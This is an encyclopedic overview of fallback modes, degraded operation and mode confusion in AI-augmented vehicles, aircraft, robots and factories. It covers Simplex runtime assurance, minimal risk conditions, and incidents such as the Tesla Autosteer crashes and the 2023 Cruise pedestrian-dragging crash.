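# Fallback Modes for AI-Augmented Systems and the Mode Confusion They Can Cause

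## What fallback modes and mode confusion are

In an AI-augmented system, a learned model advises, controls or filters alongside conventional software and people. If the model fails or someone switches it off, the rest of the system usually keeps running in a fallback mode. For example, a car with driver assistance can keep itself in its lane on a motorway and hold its distance from the vehicle ahead. If the steering help stops while the speed control stays on, the car still slows and accelerates by itself, so a driver who is not watching the dashboard may think both functions are working until the car drifts out of its lane.

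This has happened on American roads. Tesla's Autopilot combines a cruise control that keeps a following distance with Autosteer, which detects lane markings and keeps the car between them. Turning the wheel firmly enough cancelled Autosteer but left the cruise control running. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, mostly because there was too little data or the crash had another cause. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) attributes 111 of the remaining 467 to road departures after the driver had inadvertently switched off Autosteer. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 55 of these in more detail and reports that 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode Autosteer.

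Nothing in these cars had broken. The logs don't show what drivers believed, so the confusion is an inference, and NHTSA blames inattention as well as design. Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis, but its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), which covers 2,031,220 cars, lists drivers who "fail to recognize when the feature is canceled or not engaged" among the risks.

### The basic terms

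A mode is a system state that determines how the system responds to a given input or event. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, illustrate the idea with a universal remote control. The owner presses the VCR button and starts a film. When the telephone rings, the owner presses mute, but nothing happens because mute works only in television mode. The remote has no display to show which mode is on.

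Pressing mute there is a mode error, an action that suits the mode the operator has in mind but not the mode the system is in. The mistaken belief behind it is mode confusion. The term also covers knowing which mode is on but being wrong about how it works, which seems to be common. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether drivers know which assistance features their cars have, starts from the observation that many drivers misjudge their vehicle's automation. An operator with mode awareness, the opposite of mode confusion, knows the current mode, what it does and what will change it. Most early research on the subject dealt with airline cockpits.

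Degraded operation is continued service with some functions or protections missing. ERA, the European Union's railway agency, publishes a legal definition that ties it to "an unplanned event that prevents the normal delivery of train services". The *GRT Glossary or Railway Terminology Issue 7* (2023), part of the British railway rule book, lists trains passing signals at danger, staff signalling by hand and manual setting of routes as examples. The term is wider in air traffic control. EUROCONTROL's *Degraded Modes Safety for Operational Engineering* (2009), a brochure from the European air traffic organisation, places degraded modes between normal operations and a crisis, and includes a short-staffed control room among them. It also treats the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, which killed 71 people, as a case of degraded operation, although the flight data system was being updated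 at the time. The wider usage is more helpful for judging safety because it covers missing functions whether or not their absence was planned.

Fallback and degradation can occur together or separately. When a spare computer takes over and does everything the original did, the system has fallen back without degrading. A control room with too few controllers is degraded even though no equipment has changed mode.

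Many fallback modes are deterministic, meaning that the system runs on fixed rules or conventional control and gives the same output for the same input and state. A trained network can also give the same output each time, but fixed rules let engineers write down beforehand what the system will do in each state.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational systems

After a fault, a fail-safe system stops working and goes to a harmless state, while a fail-operational system keeps working. The choice depends largely on whether a harmless state exists. A lift can stop between floors, but an airliner at cruising altitude has to keep flying.

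Engineers use terms such as "fail-operational" loosely. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reports that some writers call a system fail-operational only if it keeps its full function, while the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz also includes systems that keep up a minimal service. The paper classifies a system's behavior under any combination of faults *f* using a value *o(f)* and the system's available performance. If the system is safe and still doing its specified job, *o(f)* = 1. It is then fail-operational if its performance reaches the nominal level, which is the performance expected without faults, and fail-degraded if it falls below that level. If the system is safe but has stopped doing its job, *o(f)* = 0 and it is fail-safe. Otherwise, *o(f)* = −1 and it is fail-unsafe.

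Their example is a steering system with two electric motors and no mechanical link to the wheel. Motor A develops a fault and stops exerting any force, so motor A on its own is fail-safe. If motor B can supply all the turning force the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B can supply only part of it, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. A label therefore applies to a particular part and set of faults, and a system that is fail-operational for one fault may be unsafe for another.

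Stolte and colleagues assume that designers have fully specified the system and fully considered the limits of its technology, which is a problem for AI. A learned lane detector, for example, can miss a worn lane marking in low sun even when every component is working. Under their scheme, this is not a fault, so a fallback triggered only by faults will not start.

### Actual and believed modes

Some mismatches between the mode a system is in and the mode its user believes it is in can be fatal, while others only require some extra effort from the user. The table lists five mismatches, all from driving.

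| Actual mode | Believed mode | What the driver does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed control only | Steering and speed control | Leaves the wheel to the car | Dangerous: nobody is steering |
| No assistance | Speed control only | Waits for the car to brake | Dangerous: nobody is watching the gap |
| Cruise control engaged, driver overriding it with the accelerator | Cruise control off | Lifts off the accelerator to slow down | Dangerous: the car resumes its stored speed |
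| Steering and speed control | Speed control only | Steers by hand | Mostly wasted effort |
| Lane detection working | Lane detection lost | Watches the lane more closely | Wasted effort, and less trust in the next warning |

In the first two cases, neither the driver nor the car does a task that needs doing. In the cruise-control case, the driver expects too little of the automation, and it acts when nobody wants it to. Overestimating the automation is therefore not the only danger. Besides the effort it takes at the time, the last case can cause problems later. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silence Is Not Assurance* that drivers who get repeated false warnings may come to discount them or switch the function off.

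### How a rule-bound machine surprises its operator

The cruise-control case happened to Degani. Driving in slow traffic on a wet night, he set the cruise control to 40 mph. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at about 60 mph for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten about the cruise control, and the car had no indicator to remind him. He lifted his foot off the accelerator and let the car slow on the ramp. Just below 40 mph, the cruise control took over again and the car surged. He lost control of it as it entered an intersection, which was empty.

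The machine followed its rules at every step. Its operation is deterministic if each combination of internal state *s* and driver action *u* has only one response, *f(s, u)*. An engineer with the design documents knows *s*, but the driver has only the display, *d(s)*. In this car, two states had the same display: cruise control switched on with no speed set, and cruise control engaged at 40 mph while the driver overrode it. When the driver lifts their foot, the car coasts in the first state, but in the second the engine comes back in at 40 mph. A dashboard lamp would have let the driver distinguish the two states. Andre and Degani conclude that the driver and car together form a non-deterministic system, even if the driver perfectly understands its logic. They assume that the driver has no memory of earlier actions, a strong assumption that nevertheless fit Degani reasonably well after ten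 miles.

The incident also complicates the obvious remedy for the Tesla crashes, which is to suspend lane centring while the driver steers and then resume it automatically. NHTSA found that competing systems did this. The approach avoids leaving drivers in a speed-only mode they may not notice, but an automatic resumption is what surprised Degani. Such a design needs a display that shows when steering help is suspended and when it is back.

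Degani's incident involved no learned model. The argument depends only on a hidden state, so it also applies to the fixed-rule fallback of an AI-augmented system, and a learned component can make that state harder for the operator to determine. Ford publishes a list of conditions in which its lane centring does not work, including merging lanes, a turn signal, construction areas and a spare tyre. A driver could memorise the list and still be unable to tell, at a given moment, whether the camera had found a lane marking.

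### Three ways in which AI help ends

Sometimes a system tells the operator that it has lost a function. Tesla says its cars give visual and audible alerts when Autosteer is unavailable, and that they may warn the driver, restrict their speed or tell the driver to intervene when conditions limit the feature. An announced failure can still go badly if the warning comes late or the operator misreads it.

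A planned withdrawal is a decision to remove the help. For example, the same recall added an eventual suspension of Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. Maintenance of a control-room system is another example. Planning gives people time to prepare, but it does not guarantee that everyone on duty knows what is missing. EUROCONTROL asked air traffic services whether it is clear to controllers when a system is working without redundancy or in fall-back mode.

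In a silent dropout, a component stops contributing and the people who rely on it get no indication. Yang and colleagues looked for this in 39,800 seconds of driving by 13 production car models. They had no second-by-second record of whether the lane markings were visible, so they compared three imperfect signals: the lane-detection status shown to the driver, the confidence of a separate camera system behind the windscreen, and the driver's steering. A statistical model used the pattern of agreement among these signals to estimate how often each was right. The displayed status reported the lane as lost in only 47% of the seconds when markings were hard to perceive. It never changed in half of the episodes when the separate camera system's confidence stayed low for two seconds or more.

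The recordings came from a collection of difficult driving, so the figures do not describe an ordinary commute. The manufacturers' own confidence readings are secret, so the cars may sometimes have detected a line that the second camera missed. The one Honda model reported 79% of the degraded seconds, against 46% for Toyota and Lexus and 44% for Hyundai. The makes drove different routes, which weakens the comparison, but a gap that wide suggests that the missing reports are partly a design choice. The driver was already steering during 78% of the unreported seconds, so the risk lay in the other 22%.

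The Tesla crashes do not fit neatly into any of the three descriptions. The driver's own hands caused the system to stop steering, but for a driver who did not notice, the effect was the same as a silent dropout.

### Where the records are

Poor records make it hard to study fallback modes and mode confusion in cars, which would otherwise be the natural place to do so. Two fatal crashes in 2024 involved Fords in a hands-free assistance mode. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the report on them by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that without a federal requirement to record automation data, critical information remains inconsistent and inaccessible to investigators. NHTSA notes that Tesla largely receives data only for crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

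Railways and air traffic control have done better. Both have planned for degraded modes and worked in them for decades. The driver's handbook for the European train control system, for instance, has a chapter of procedures, ERA's *Degraded situations (DEG)*. When something goes wrong, public bodies investigate and usually publish their findings.

Few of those records involve machine learning. *Degradierungsverfahren hoher Automatisierungsstufen* (Diedrich, 2026), a study at the German aerospace centre DLR, examines how a digital air traffic controller should return an aircraft to a human one, but the digital controller is still a research system. The older records can show how people learn of a change of mode, what they can still see afterwards and how much work they have to take on. They are little help in predicting how often a learned component will fail or whether anyone will notice.

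### What should take over?

In one approach to fallback, called runtime assurance, a monitor tracks the complex controller and switches to a simple, verified one before the system crosses a safety limit.

Another option is to stop. When an automated vehicle cannot finish its trip, it tries to reach a stable state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. Stolte and colleagues observe that this condition is not necessarily safe. In both of the Ford crashes, the car ran into vehicles stopped in a live traffic lane, and three people in those vehicles died. The stopped cars were not automated, but an automated car that stopped in the same place would face the same danger.

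The third fallback is a person, which most driver assistance relies on today. In the Ford crashes, the assistance stayed on and did not react to the obstacle, and NTSB found that neither driver braked or steered before impact. One driver was distracted by the car's touchscreen, and the other was impaired and probably using a phone. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the general problem. People who over-rely on automation watch it less, and may fail to act because it did not alert them. The paper concludes that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident.

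Designers can combine fallback modes, but then they have to rank them. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) describes a controller that can request the driver's intervention or start an emergency stop. It leaves open whether handing control to a distracted driver is better than staying in automated mode.

Supporters of the three answers disagree on a few questions, most of them factual. One is whether a monitor can recognise in time that a learned component has gone wrong when the component itself reports nothing unusual. Another is whether the simple controller can cope with the situation in which it takes over, or only with those its designers verified. Somebody also has to decide whose risk counts, because a stop may protect the passengers but endanger the traffic behind. Supporters disagree most about how often a person who takes over has the necessary time, current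 skill and correct understanding of what has been lost.

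## The case for a simple verified controller

Engineers may be able to show that a system is safe even if they cannot show that its learned controller is safe. To do this, they add a second controller that is simple enough to verify, and make sure it can always take over in time. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed this idea in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture, and aerospace researchers later extended it into runtime assurance.

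Supporters of a simple verified controller start from the limits of testing. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the aviation threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion flight hours. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022), a hazard analysis for a hypothetical flight test, warns that conventional verification of an autonomous controller may take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. That much flight testing is impossible in practice, and it would have to start again if the network were retrained.

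Sha's 2008 position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses sorting to show how a system can safely use a program that nobody can verify. The system has a fast, unverified sorting program and a slow one, Bubble Sort, that has been proved correct. The fast program can rearrange the items in a list but cannot add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a checker goes through the list once to see whether the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program misses its deadline, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, whatever is wrong with the fast program, and even a person could take that program's place.

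Control is harder, because there is often no quick way to check whether a steering command is right. Sha's monitor therefore checks only that the command will leave the system in a state from which the simple controller can recover. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller can optimize the aircraft's performance as long as it keeps it in states where the secondary controller could keep it stable.

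The strongest form of the claim is that the combination is as trustworthy as its verified parts. Barron Associates' *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, a poster on US Air Force research led by John Schierman, equates a protected system with a "fully certified system" even though its advanced controller is uncertified. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies this to machine learning. The learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture stops this from affecting safety. A practical advantage, Hobbs and colleagues point out, is that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when they change the main controller, which matters a great deal if that controller is a network they retrain every few weeks.

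### How Simplex works

A Simplex system has an advanced controller, a baseline controller, a monitor and a switch. At each check, they go through the following steps:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command, such as an acceleration. The baseline controller works out its own command at the same time.
2. The monitor predicts where the advanced command would take the system by the next check.
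3. The monitor tests whether the baseline controller could keep the system safe from there onwards.
4. If it could, the switch passes on the advanced command. Otherwise, it passes on the baseline command.

The third step is the important one, and it is stricter than checking whether the system is safe now. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no safety rule. The safe set is smaller and contains only the states from which the baseline controller can keep the system inside the constraint set indefinitely. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 mph is in the constraint set, because it hasn't hit anything yet, but not in the safe set.

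Let *F(x, u)* be the state that follows when a system in state *x* receives command *u*. Engineers define the safe set so that the baseline command, given in any state in the set, leads to another state in the set. The switch passes on the advanced command only if *F(x, u)* is also in the set, and otherwise passes on the baseline command. A system that starts in the safe set therefore never leaves it, whatever the advanced controller proposes. This proof does not depend on how the advanced controller works, so it applies unchanged to conventional software and neural networks.

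The baseline controller still depends on the rest of the system. Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify. Faults in the advanced controller must not be able to corrupt the baseline controller or the switching software, the baseline controller must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. A neural network that uses up all the processor time could keep the baseline controller from running on time without issuing a bad command.

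Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance or have the monitor simulate the baseline controller at each check. Simulation is more practical for complicated systems. Hobbs and colleagues note that with simulation, the planner proposing the escape route doesn't need to be verified either, because if it fails to find a new route, the system can follow the last one that passed the check. Engineers still have to trust the check and the system's ability to follow the route.

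Some newer designs replace the switch with a filter that changes the advanced controller's command only as much as safety requires. This gives a smoother ride, but it also removes the clear moment when one controller hands over to the other, which may make it harder for an operator to notice the filter intervening.

### A worked example

Consider a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The baseline controller's only job is to stop. It takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 4 m/s². If *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction delay and *a* the braking rate, the stopping distance is

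*d = vt + v²/(2a)* = 10 + 50 = 60 m.

If the monitor checks every 0.1 s, the car could be just outside this distance at one check and 2 m further on at the next, so the monitor has to add 2 m and switch at 62 m. This assumes that the advanced controller holds a steady speed between checks. If it could be accelerating at 2 m/s², the car might be going slightly faster when the baseline takes over, and the monitor would have to switch at about 63.1 m.

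| Road | Reaction | Braking | Check margin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, braking at 4 m/s² | 10 m | 50 m | 2 m | 62 m |
| Wet, braking at 2 m/s² | 10 m | 100 m | 2 m | 112 m |

If wet ground halves the braking force, the car needs 110 m to stop, not counting the margin for checking. The proof, though valid, assumed a dry road, so a monitor that still switches at 62 m will work as designed and the car will hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s (50 km/h).

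The usual response is to prove safety for a range of conditions instead of just one. Hobbs and colleagues describe methods that keep a system safe for every disturbance within stated bounds. In this example, the monitor would be designed for the worst braking the car might have, so it would always switch at 112 m. On a dry road, it would take control from the AI with 50 m to spare. Alternatively, the car could slow down. If its sensors only reach 62 m ahead, it has to stay below about 14.6 m/s on the wet road. A third option is to measure the grip and adjust the threshold, but then safety also depends on that measurement.

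### Switching back

Once the danger has passed, a person or an automatic rule must decide when to return control from the baseline controller to the AI. If control returns as soon as the monitor's test succeeds again, the system can alternate rapidly between the two controllers, which engineers call chatter. Suppose the car is following a lorry at 20 m/s, and the monitor's test allows for the lorry stopping instantly. With a gap of around 62 m, a reading of 61.9 m applies the brakes and a reading of 62.1 m a moment later releases them. Chatter wears out equipment and is unpleasant for passengers.

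Hysteresis prevents repeated switching between modes by setting separate thresholds for leaving a mode and returning to it. The baseline might take over at 62 m and hand back only at 75 m, so that small errors in the readings don't trigger repeated switches. Other systems stay in the fallback mode until a different condition is met, such as a fixed delay or a reset by an operator. In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of NASA recommendations, Brat and Pai (2023) ask designers to show that switching between the main function and the fallback does not itself cause instability.

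However, hysteresis makes the mode harder to work out from outside. Between 62 and 75 m, either controller may be active, depending on which threshold the car crossed last. As with Degani's cruise control, the driver needs a display to tell which controller is active.

### What engineers have built

The best-known success is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor was shouting over the radio for the student to recover when Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This is the Simplex pattern with a person as the advanced controller. The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow in its one recovery manoeuvre,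 and starts the manoeuvre when that path would come within a set buffer of the terrain.

Auto GCAS also shows how short the acceptable period for switching can be. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and began a recovery when they felt they had to. Engineers concluded from the results that pilots would not consider the system a nuisance if it acted with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Acting earlier interrupts pilots who have the situation under control, but the system can't wait much longer without losing its margin for error.

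There is less evidence on learned controllers, and it is newer. Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, describe a system that their company, Liveline Technologies, has run in automotive plants since 2023. A learned policy adjusts the machine settings while a conventional PID controller runs in parallel. PID controllers are a standard design that corrects a process according to the size, duration and rate of change of its error. The PID controller takes over when the learned policy is unavailable or proposes settings outside the permitted range, or when an operator overrides the policy.

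Gu and colleagues measured stability with *C*pk, the distance from the average output to the nearest specification limit divided by three standard deviations. It averaged 2.63 without control, 3.05 with the PID controller and between 3.37 and 3.81 with the learned policy. This fits Sha's picture of a good-enough baseline and a better advanced controller. But an index of 2.63 already puts the nearest limit almost eight standard deviations from the average, so the figures are more useful for judging quality than danger. The uncontrolled figure comes from a simulation, and all the data come from the company's dashboards, which no outsider has audited.

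The fallback took over while the company was replacing models and, in an early deployment, when the policy chose settings that made operators uncomfortable. Production continued every time, and the company attributes no safety incidents to the learned policy, but the paper does not give the number of these events. None of them involved a policy heading for a dangerous state, so they show that the handover works smoothly but not that it would prevent an accident. The range check is also weaker than the Simplex test, because a series of permitted settings could still take a process to a state from which the PID controller cannot recover it.

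Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, come closer to Simplex. In their framework, learned models propose and rank actions, but a set of fixed rules decides which actions the robot may take. One rule asks whether the robot could still brake safely after the action. If no proposed action passes, the robot works down an ordered list of fallbacks:

1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
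2. Reverse to the last state in which a permitted action existed.
3. Search again with a larger number of candidate actions.
4. Ask a human to take over by remote control.

They tested several versions in simulation, with 600 episodes for each. Four of them show what each part adds.

| Version | Task success | Collisions | Use of fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 54% | 18% | 0% |
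| With a simple collision check | 53% | 11% | 6% |
| With the full set of fixed rules | 55% | 4% | 11% |
| With the fixed rules and learned ranking | 62% | 3% | 8% |

Almost all of the safety gain came from the fixed rules, and checking beyond the next step made a large difference. The learned ranking mainly helped the robot complete its work, and it reduced use of the fallback list from 11% to 8%. Those percentages combine brief stops with calls for human help, which have very different consequences. The tests did not use a physical robot.

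### Monitors that share the AI's sensors

The stopping calculation needs the distance to the obstacle. If the monitor gets this from the same camera as the AI, and the camera misses a parked lorry, both will treat the road as clear. The monitor will then approve every command until the crash. This is the most serious objection to runtime assurance for AI, because many failures of learned systems are failures of perception, and even a perfect switching rule can't correct them.

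Using the AI's own confidence as the monitor doesn't solve the problem. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can be confidently wrong in conditions it has never seen, and that its confidence shares all of its blind spots. Running a second copy of the same software doesn't solve it either, because a design fault will affect both copies.

Supporters reply that a proper design would not do this. Brat and Pai recommend that the monitor and the backup keep working in conditions that disable the main function, and that the monitor check that its inputs are valid. A car could use radar for the monitor and a camera for the AI, with different teams writing the software. This makes a shared failure less likely, although heavy rain or an unusual obstacle might still defeat both sensors.

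The case for a simple verified controller is stronger for some hazards than for others. Auto GCAS has a relatively easy task because it compares the aircraft's path with a stored map of the terrain, which doesn't move. A monitor for city traffic has to detect pedestrians, which may require a learned model. If it does, engineers again have to verify a learned model, which the simple controller was supposed to avoid.

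Even Auto GCAS relies on its navigation data. A large enough error in that data could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore made it block the manoeuvre when a supporting subsystem fails. This is sensible, but the pilot then needs to know that the protection is gone.

### Hazards outside the model

In the robot results, every action chosen in the last two versions had passed the fixed rules, yet 3% to 4% of the episodes still included a collision. Zhong and colleagues state that their proof covers which rules the system enforces, not physical safety. They give the examples of a transparent obstacle that the depth sensor misses, a load that changes the stopping distance, and a person who steps into the robot's path after the check. The baseline controller can also have gaps of its own, such as lacking safety data that the normal mode had.

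One reply from supporters is to search systematically for the missing hazards before building anything. The neural-network flight test team used a method called System Theoretic Process Analysis, which starts from the losses they want to prevent and works back to the control actions that could cause them. Brat and Pai add that designers should verify that the conditions they assumed for the monitor and the fallback match actual operating conditions. These steps will find many hazards, though no method can show that the list is complete.

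The other reply is to keep the AI itself as safe as possible, so that the system rarely needs its fallback. Supporters disagree on this point. According to Brat and Pai, the industry standard ASTM F3269-21 allows runtime assurance around functions that have not gone through the traditional assurance process, but warns against using runtime assurance to make up for poor design. Brat and Pai would not relax the requirements for the main function at all.

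Simple arithmetic supports the stricter view. Hobbs and colleagues report that test pilots trusted Auto GCAS more when they knew it was 98% reliable. Suppose this means that the system catches 49 out of every 50 dangerous situations. That is excellent protection for a competent pilot who almost never needs it. But if an AI got into danger once every 1,000 hours, the same system would let through one accident every 50,000 hours, far more often than once in a billion hours. Runtime assurance can only replace confidence in the AI if the monitor and baseline controller, including their sensors and assumptions, are close to perfect.

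### Operators who can override the fallback

The Simplex proof does not include a human operator. Sha would reply that a person is just another component that nobody can verify. In one of his examples, a patient presses a button for more morphine after surgery. The pump must limit the dose itself so that it is safe however often the patient presses.

This works when every human command goes through the switch, but in many vehicles people can bypass it. Suppose the baseline controller in the worked example starts braking for an obstacle the driver hasn't seen. The driver thinks the AI is still in control and is braking for no reason, so they press the accelerator. If the accelerator overrides the brakes, the 60 m calculation no longer applies. The driver's mistake is mode confusion, which a proof about the machine alone cannot rule out.

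Keeping the override may be better than removing it. F-16 pilots can interrupt the Auto GCAS manoeuvre and turn the whole system off, and Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped pilots to trust it. One pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers accordingly ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. The system also signals to the pilot when a manoeuvre starts and ends, and it uses a manoeuvre that pilots already know from training. A simple baseline controller is therefore easier for people to predict as well as easier to verify.

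Designers can also include the operator in the hazard analysis. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) did this in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* for an app that recommends walking trails. They found that their first monitoring plan did not ensure that anyone regularly checked the dashboard, or that staff would keep responding after too many notifications. The app is far less dangerous than an aircraft, but the same gap could exist in any system whose last fallback is to alert a person. This kind of analysis can identify the problem and suggest a procedure, but it cannot prove mathematically that the procedure will work.

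### When the only simple controller is a brake

Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance if a simple controller can do the whole job, because the extra parts add cost and new ways to fail. Runtime assurance fits best when a simple controller can keep people safe but can't do the work well. The factory is a fair example, since the PID controller can keep production going for as long as necessary.

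For city driving, engineers can verify a controller that brakes, but they don't have a simple one that can negotiate a busy junction. If the AI fails there, a verified fallback can do little except stop the car, so the guarantee depends on the assumption that a stopped car is safe.

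## The case for stopping or reducing traffic

Railways have made stopping the default for more than a century. On many lines, a small electric current runs through the rails of each section of track and holds up a relay, which lets the signal at the entrance show green. A train's wheels and axles short-circuit the current, so the relay drops under its own weight and the signal turns red. A flat battery or a cut wire has the same effect. Air pressure in a pipe along the train similarly holds the brakes off, so if a coupling breaks and the pipe parts, both halves of the train brake automatically.

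The main advantage of this principle is that engineers don't have to foresee every fault. A signal stays green only while there is continuous evidence that the track is clear, and losing that evidence stops the train. A runtime monitor, by contrast, has to detect danger before it acts. Stopping also takes almost no computation and works even if nobody is alert. The signals behind a stopped train keep the next one out of its section.

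There are exceptions. A train on fire in a tunnel may be safer if it keeps going until it is outside.

### The minimal risk condition

The closest equivalent on the road is the minimal risk condition. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, requires the vehicle to be stopped as well as stable. A level 3 system may rely on a person to bring the car to this condition, but a level 4 system has to do so itself, even if the passenger is asleep. If a failure disables the automated driving system completely, the vehicle may have a cruder backup that brakes the car to a stop in its current path.

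Under J3016, the minimal risk condition depends on the failure and the surroundings, and it may be a stop in a live traffic lane. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, objected to this in an essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2022). He argued that if the condition is whatever the system can manage at the time, every system that can stop will achieve it, and the difference between levels 3 and 4 disappears. He proposed separating the attainable condition from the expected one. Suppose a car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to find the hard shoulder. Stopping in its lane may be the best it can do, but the rest of the car still works, so the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder. By this standard, an automated system that stops in the lane has failed.

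### What makes a state safe

A system must be able to reach its fallback state with whatever still works, and that state must be stable and must not endanger people nearby. The car that hit the deer can't reach the shoulder, so the shoulder doesn't meet the first requirement. A car stopped in a live lane is stable but endangers people nearby, because roads have no signals that keep following traffic out of that section of road.

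For a legged robot, stability is the difficult part. Freezing it in mid-stride can make it fall, because a walking robot relies on its next step to catch its weight. In a simple model, a robot moving at speed *v*, with its centre of mass at height *h*, can come to rest only if it has support at least

*v*√(*h/g*)

ahead of that centre, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 m/s and a height of 0.9 m, this is about 0.3 m. If the planted foot reaches only 0.15 m ahead and the other leg freezes in the air, the robot tips forward over its toes.

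A better fallback is for a walking robot to finish its step and then stand still, but this requires working motors, balance sensors and a controller. The robot also has to do this quickly. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, that a robot's body keeps moving while it senses and computes, so a target can be out of date before the robot acts on it. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) give the example, in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, of a failed robot that "enters a safe mode and/or provides alerts to the human". Engineers still have to work out which mode is safe at each point in a walking robot's stride.

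### Slowing down when stopping is impossible

An airliner can wait in a holding pattern only as long as its fuel lasts. After an equipment failure, air traffic services may therefore restrict flights so that controllers have fewer aircraft to handle.

The average number of aircraft in a sector is their entry rate multiplied by the time each one spends there. If 60 aircraft enter every hour and each takes 12 minutes to cross, controllers have 12 to look after at once. Halving the entry rate brings this down to six, but only after 12 minutes, when the aircraft already inside have left. Reducing the entry rate therefore helps controllers little in the first few minutes, when they may still be finding out what has failed.

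Slowing a car helps even before it stops. The car in the earlier worked example needs 60 m to stop from 20 m/s on a dry road, but only 17.5 m from 10 m/s. J3016 describes a level 3 system that loses a radar sensor, asks the person to take over, and keeps driving for several seconds, slowing down as it waits. This gives the person more time to respond, but a slow car on a fast road is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

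### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. It then tried to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition, and dragged her about 20 feet. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the crash for Cruise and published its report with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines.

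| Time from impact | Event | Response of the car's software |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 s | The pedestrian and a Nissan in the next lane are on converging paths | Predicts both paths but does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian | Loses steady track of her about a second later |
| −0.25 s | She is in the Cruise car's lane | Detects occupied space and commands braking and steering |
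| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, then runs over her | Classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The car stops | Starts to pull over 0.05 s later |
| 5.8 s | A wheel has been slipping against her legs | Enters a degraded mode and slows down |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good | |

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains the rule behind the second movement. After a collision, the software chose between pulling over and staying put, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Here it misclassified the collision as a side impact and chose to pull over. A side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

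The car, which had started moving because of a wrong diagnosis, might have continued for as much as 100 feet. According to the software engineer Dan Luu, who published notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, it stopped early because one wheel was spinning on the pedestrian's leg and the software mistook the difference in wheel speeds for a failed sensor.

Supporters of a plain stop can fairly cite this case. The car had already stopped, and the dragging injuries happened because it moved again to find a better place to stop. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who may be underneath. He suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking streets may have led the designers to favour moving. Cruise updated the software and said that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. The company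 estimated that the original fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

The case also shows why the railway principle is hard to apply to AI. A dead track circuit turns the signal red, but a learned system that misreads a scene still produces an answer, which may look just like a correct one. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so there was no fault report to trigger a stop. Koopman advises readers to assume that both documents present the facts as favourably to Cruise as possible, so their admissions about the software are more credible than their excuses for it.

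### The Waymo stoppages

Waymo's cars had the opposite problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out many traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle halts and then takes its turn. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the answer before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

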